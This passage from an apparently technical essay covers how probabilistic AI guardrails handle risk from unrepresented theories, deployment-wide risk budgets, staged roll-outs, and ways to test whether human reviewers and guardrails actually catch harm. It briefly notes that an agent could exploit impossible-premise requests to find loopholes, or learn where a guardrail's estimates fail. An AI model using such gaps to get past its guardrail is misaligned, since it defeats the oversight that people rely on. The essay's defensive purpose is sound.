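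A guardrail needs both allowances, and they can matter together when neither does alone. At C = 0.01, the hospital update passes with the margin for computational error, at 0.0056. It also passes with r = 0.005 under the worst-case rule, at 0.0076. With both, the total is

0.995 × 0.0056 + 0.005 = 0.0106,

and the guardrail refuses. A designer who tests each allowance separately would miss this.

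### Requests with nearly impossible premises

In their 2025 paper on Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues propose a filter for a related weakness. A guardrail often has to estimate the probability of harm given some premise, for example the probability that deleting old patient records causes harm given that a full backup exists. This is the probability of both the harm and the premise divided by the probability of the premise. If the premise is impossible, the result is zero divided by zero, so any answer satisfies the training objective, and the network could give one that suits an agent looking for a loophole. Bengio and colleagues propose rejecting such requests as unsafe. The guardrail could also reject requests whose premise is merely very improbable, especially if harm could result, or refer them to a person.

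The residual gives another reason to do this. Accepting a premise works like observing it, so it changes r by the same formula as any other evidence. Suppose the premise has a probability of one in a million under the represented theories and one in a thousand under the catch-all hypothesis. A residual of 0.005 then rises to about 0.83, and the guardrail would be relying on theories that probably don't apply to the situation the premise describes.

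A simple cut-off would reject ordinary work if it were applied to a whole session, though. Long, detailed premises are always improbable, even when they are true, just as every possible record of 20 yes-or-no observations had a probability of about one in a million, and a real agent's session contains far more detail than that. The designer could apply the cut-off only to claims the agent asks the guardrail to assume, such as the existence of the backup, and leave out facts the system has recorded directly.

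The filter cannot replace a residual. The hospital update would pass the filter because its premises are ordinary, but the list of theories would still omit an undiscovered fault in the update.

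## Applying the rule to many actions and checking that it works

A guardrail may judge thousands of actions a year, and a rule that treats the residual sensibly for one action can give a badly wrong total risk. Suppose the residual r is 0.001 and the guardrail applies the worst-case rule to 1,000 actions that are harmless under every represented theory. The rule assigns each action a harm probability of 0.001. If these risks were independent, the chance of at least one harm would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

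But the risks from the 1,000 actions may not be independent. If one list of theories covers all the actions, they can do harm only if the list contains no adequate theory, in which case any or all of them might. The chance of any harm at all is then at most 0.1%.

If 1,000 actions each carry a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm, the expected number of harms is one, whether the risks are independent or come from a shared gap. Independent risks tend to produce a few scattered harms, while a shared gap gives a one-in-a-thousand chance that all 1,000 actions cause harm. A hospital that is exposed to all 1,000 actions but can lose its records only once is much safer with the shared gap. A vendor sending an update to 1,000 hospitals expects the same number of losses in both cases, and may well prefer a few scattered losses to a small chance of losing everything at once.

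Most deployments fall in between. A mistaken theory of how updates treat databases affects every update, but it probably doesn't affect sending emails. If the 1,000 actions fall into 20 kinds whose gaps are unrelated, the chance of any harm is at most 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%.

The represented theories need the same care. If the hospital update's p of 0.0026 applied independently to each of 1,000 updates, the chance of losing records at least once would be 93%. The correct figure is 78%, because the guardrail is unsure which of its two theories is true, and the same theory holds for all 1,000 updates. In its guidance, the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, calls the randomness of events aleatory uncertainty and doubt about the model itself epistemic uncertainty. Only the aleatory part varies independently from one update to the next.

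### A limit for the whole deployment

A threshold for single actions doesn't limit their total risk. If the hospital approves 50 updates that are each exactly at C = 0.01, and their risks are independent, it has about a 40% chance of losing its records, even though each update passed the test of benefit against loss. A hospital that finds 40% unacceptable either has set L too low or needs a second limit.

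Bengio and colleagues set two limits in their 2026 design. The trigger α applies to each output, and a separate limit, A_safe, applies to the whole deployment. A_safe caps how far the guarded system may raise the log-odds of harm above those of a system that always abstains. They warn that many releases, each acceptable by itself, could add up to a larger effect.

Their way of measuring a single release makes this easy to miss because it holds the rest of the deployment fixed. Suppose harm has a probability of one in a million if the system always abstains, and each of 1,000 releases adds another one in a million. Measured their way, any one release raises the probability from 1,000 to 1,001 in a million, and the log-odds by only 0.001. The whole deployment raises the probability from 1 to 1,001 in a million, and the log-odds by 6.9, but the thousand single-release increases in log-odds add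 up to only 1.0.

Bengio and colleagues therefore say that a designer must check or assume the deployment-wide condition separately, and that a concrete design must establish how the individual rises combine. If that relation is known and the number of releases is fixed, a designer could divide A_safe among the releases, using either a fixed threshold or a running budget. Bengio and colleagues leave resets and changing thresholds to future work.

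Ordinary probabilities are easier to combine. However the risks depend on one another, the chance of any harm is at most

r + the sum of the actions' values of p,

provided that r covers the gap shared by all the actions. Suppose the hospital allows a total of 0.01 for the year and r is 0.001. Charging the residual once leaves 0.009, which is enough for 1,000 actions at 0.000009 each, or for three updates like the one in the example. Charging it for every action uses up the budget after ten actions, even if they only read the clock. For actions of unrelated kinds, the designer should charge it once per kind. A running budget also needs a reserve for emergencies, or routine work in spring could block a security fix in autumn.

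### What safe outcomes teach

If the residual is one doubt shared across actions, each safe action is evidence about it. The worst-case rule assumes that harm is certain if the catch-all hypothesis is true. Anyone who believed this would have to drop the hypothesis after the first safe action, because it gave that outcome a probability of zero, and the residual would be zero from the second action on. A designer who wants the rule to keep working therefore has to justify it as a policy applied anew to each action, rather than as a belief.

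A base rate allows more gradual learning. The catch-all hypothesis makes no predictions of its own, but b supplies one for this kind of evidence, since it gives n safe actions a probability of (1 − b)ⁿ. If the actions are comparable and nothing else in the data bears on the residual,

updated r = r(1 − b)ⁿ / (r(1 − b)ⁿ + (1 − r)(1 − p)ⁿ).

With r starting at 0.02 and p = 0.0026 for each action, this gives:

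| Base rate b | r after 1 safe action | After 10 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.0181 | 0.0073 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.0199 | 0.0186 | 0.0139 |
| 0.001 | 0.0200 | 0.0203 | 0.0216 |

A safe record quickly rules out unknown explanations that predict frequent harm, but is only weak evidence against those that predict rare harm. In the last row, r even rises, because the catch-all predicts safety slightly better than the represented theories do.

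Treating b as exactly 0.1 overstates how far r falls. Suppose 0.1 is instead the designer's average guess for b, based on a prior equivalent to seeing one harm in ten imaginary cases. Fifty safe actions then have a probability of 9/59 under the catch-all, about 0.15 instead of 0.005, and r falls only to 0.0035.

A designer who can't defend any value of b can still limit how much the residual adds to the next action's harm probability. That amount is r × q. After 50 safe actions, r is almost zero if q is high, and the product is small if q is low. The product peaks at 0.00017, when q is about 0.02, and no prior belief about q can make it larger. Before the first action, it could have been as high as 0.02. The hospital update's total is now at most about 0.0028, so the guardrail can approve it at the higher residual without estimating q.

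Conservative Bayesian inference, a family of methods for assessing critical software, takes the same approach. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, considers every prior consistent with them, and reports the least favourable result. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives worst-case probabilities that software will keep running without failure.

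### Going slowly at first

Someone has to take the first 50 actions before there is a record of safe operation. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes a staged roll-out that keeps the risk acceptable while safe operation adds evidence for wider use.

Suppose r is 0.02 and b is 0.1 for the vendor with 1,000 hospitals, and the same gap lies behind every installation. Updating all the hospitals at once has a 2% chance of destroying about 100 databases, so the expected loss from the residual is two databases. If the vendor updates one hospital at a time and stops at the first loss, the expected loss is at most 0.02 databases. Staging reduces the number of databases lost, but the chance of losing at least one is still about 2%, because a fault with a one-in-ten chance of destroying each database will almost certainly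 destroy at least one of the 1,000.

Careful assessment beforehand doesn't remove the need to check that the rule works. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where such assessments went badly wrong.

### When a clean record misleads

All of this depends on the actions counted as safe being safe and comparable. Delayed harm can violate the first condition. If a faulty update corrupts backups and nobody notices for a month, only updates more than a month old can be counted as safe. If only ten of the 50 are that old, and b is back at 0.1, r is 0.0073 instead of 0.0001. Staging fails for the same reason if the vendor moves on to the next hospital before a loss could show up.

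New kinds of action break the second. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that moves to a new setting, where it should meet fewer adverse scenarios. The example starts with 80% confidence that the vehicle is reliable enough. After 200 scenarios without failure in the new setting, confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises it only to about 89.9%, where it levels off because more driving in the old setting can't show whether the new one is different.

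Selection is harder to spot. A guardrail that approves actions because they resemble earlier successes will build up a long clean record of nearly identical actions. If the 50 safe updates were five different updates installed ten times each, and all ten installations of each update had to succeed or fail together, r falls only to 0.012. The record also leaves out the actions the guardrail refused, where a missing theory might matter most.

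*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that further successful tests can eventually lower an assessor's worst-case confidence in a system, if the assessor allows some probability that the outcomes of successive runs are positively correlated. In one example, an assessor is 75% sure that a safety system fails at most once in 100,000 demands and wants confidence that it fails less than once in 10,000. As tests succeed, the assessor's worst-case confidence rises at first and then falls. A reliable system would produce a very long record without failures, but so would tests that are too easy or a checking procedure that misses failures.

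If the software might have no faults at all, confidence levels off below certainty instead of collapsing. For an assessor who starts 70% sure that the software has no faults and gives positive correlation a 10% chance, the formula levels off at about 0.7/(0.7 + 0.1), or 87.5%. More tests of the same kind then don't help, and the assessor needs a different kind of evidence.

Salako and Zhao also find cases in which a record with a few failures supports more confidence than a perfect one. This is because an isolated failure is evidence that failures don't come in long runs and that somebody would notice them. A hospital with a perfect record could get some of the same reassurance by deleting a test database and checking whether its monitoring reports the deletion.

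### Spending leftover probability on questions

A guardrail with a referral band first estimates harm and may then ask a person, as a separate step. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a learner that treats asking as part of the probability calculation, and proves that the learner asks less and less often.

The learner imitates a person, called the demonstrator. It keeps many models of how the demonstrator chooses actions and updates their weights whenever the demonstrator acts. At each step, it makes a shortlist of plausible models, with α setting the cut-off as in the Proposition 4.5 guardrail. For each action, the learner then takes the lowest probability that any shortlisted model assigns to that action.

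Suppose one model assigns probability 0.9 to the demonstrator installing an update and 0.1 to waiting, while another assigns 0.6 and 0.4. The lowest values are 0.6 for installing and 0.1 for waiting. They sum to 0.7, so the learner installs with probability 0.6, waits with probability 0.1, and asks the demonstrator to choose with probability 0.3. If the models agreed completely, the lowest values would sum to 1 and the learner wouldn't ask.

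Let θ be the probability of asking at a given step, w the prior weight of the true model and A the number of possible actions. Cohen and colleagues prove that

expected sum of θ³ over all future steps ≤ (A/α³)(24/w + 12).

An endless sum can be finite only if its terms shrink toward zero, so the learner asks less and less often, although it may never stop. They also prove that the learner's choices approach the demonstrator's as long as the true model stays on the shortlist. An event that would have been extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge stays unlikely with the learner in charge.

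With two actions, w = 0.1 and α = 0.001, the bound on the sum in these guarantees is about 5 × 10¹¹. The last guarantee constrains even a single step only if the event's probability under the demonstrator is below about 10⁻³⁴⁵⁰. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α unfortunate and don't know whether it can be improved.

The learner did much better in practice. In the toy example, a travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients, who quit if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The learner had about half a million models and an α of 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit. Only about three in eight steps called for a recommendation, so it asked on about 4% of those steps.

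A guardrail designer could borrow the idea that answers should reduce future questions, which doesn't happen under the worst-case rule. But the leftover probability in this learner comes from disagreement among represented models, so it is not the residual. The proofs also assume that one of those models is true, which Cohen and colleagues concede is often unrealistic. If every model has the same blind spot, the models agree, and the learner acts without asking.

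A designer could partly fill that gap by also referring a random share of actions, perhaps one in 50, whatever the theories predict. Few of these referrals would prevent harm, but they would provide the random sample needed to estimate the base rate without bias.

### Hiding a theory on purpose

The most direct check on a rule for the residual is to remove a theory known to be true and see what the guardrail does. No published test of a harm guardrail seems to do this. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) comes close in theory. It analyses an agent whose beliefs can't represent its situation correctly, and concludes that rewarding honesty more than flattery isn't enough to make such an agent honest. But it studies the agent's own choices, not a guardrail's.

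The exploding bandit game would suit a first test because its 1,024 candidate theories always included the true one, and Bengio and colleagues have published their code. An experimenter could delete the true theory at the start of an episode and leave the rest of the game unchanged.

Deleting that one theory might be too mild a test, since ten others differ from it in only one position. But a difference of one position can change the decision. If an action's true average reward is one unit below the explosion level, it explodes about 16% of the time. A neighbouring theory that puts the average two units below predicts 2.3%. With C at 0.1, the guardrail should refuse the action, but it would allow it if it relied on the neighbouring theory. A harder test would delete all 56 theories within two positions of the truth.

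The experimenter should run each rule with the true theory present and with it hidden, and count explosions, refusals, referrals and reward. The "cheating" guardrail, which has access to the truth, could stand in for the person who answers referrals, with some errors added for realism. To imitate a true residual of 0.02, the experimenter can give the results a weight of 98% when the theory is present and 2% when it is hidden. This is better than hiding the theory in 2% of episodes, which would leave too few episodes with the theory hidden.

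Unlike the hospital, the experimenter can also measure q by counting how often actions explode when the theory is missing. That would show how much a designer loses by guessing q.

With r and b fixed, an averaging guardrail makes the same decisions as one with no residual and a different C, so testing it would show little more than whether a lower threshold prevents explosions, which it surely does. A residual can do better than a fixed threshold only if it changes with the situation, for instance by rising when the observed rewards are surprising under every remaining theory. The experimenter therefore needs to include a guardrail with a varying residual and compare it with a fixed threshold that refuses equally often.

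The simplest theories to hide from a working guardrail are those already missing from its training data. A reviewer can collect software faults published after that data ends, reconstruct the updates that contained them, and mix those updates with harmless ones from the same period. The reviewer then counts how many faulty updates the guardrail approves and how many harmless ones it blocks.

### Signs of trouble in use

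If the guardrail refuses nearly every action, r is usually too large for C. A reviewer can confirm this by asking the guardrail to approve a harmless action, such as reading the server's clock, because only the residual could cause it to refuse.

It can be harder to notice when approvals don't change with r, because the system appears to work. The reviewer should replay a day's requests with several values of r. Some approvals can correctly stay the same, because a base rate equal to C makes r irrelevant and many actions are nowhere near the threshold. But at C = 0.01 and b = 0.1, raising r to 0.1 lowers the limit on p to zero. If the guardrail still approves the hospital update, it isn't using the residual at all, perhaps because it drops the catch-all from a shortlist before making the decision.

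The third sign is that reviewers always approve referrals. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. Careful reviewers could also have a rate this high, since most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. If only one request in 100 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them. To tell careful reviewers from careless ones, a designer has to plant dangerous requests and count how many the reviewers stop.

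Anthropic did this with its 1,053 planted commands. According to a post by the vendor Hyrax, people stopped 13.6% of them. Their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's stayed flat. Reviewers like these would fall far short of the catch rate that made referral the best choice for the hospital update, which was at least 45% under the regret criterion and 79% under gamma-maximin.

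The same post says that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, compared with 3% of single prompts. People may disagree with plans more often, but they also seem to read them. A guardrail could therefore send related actions to the reviewer as one plan, which would also show their combined risk.

An agent that proposes actions may also learn where the guardrail's estimates go wrong, so a designer should repeat these checks whenever the agent changes.
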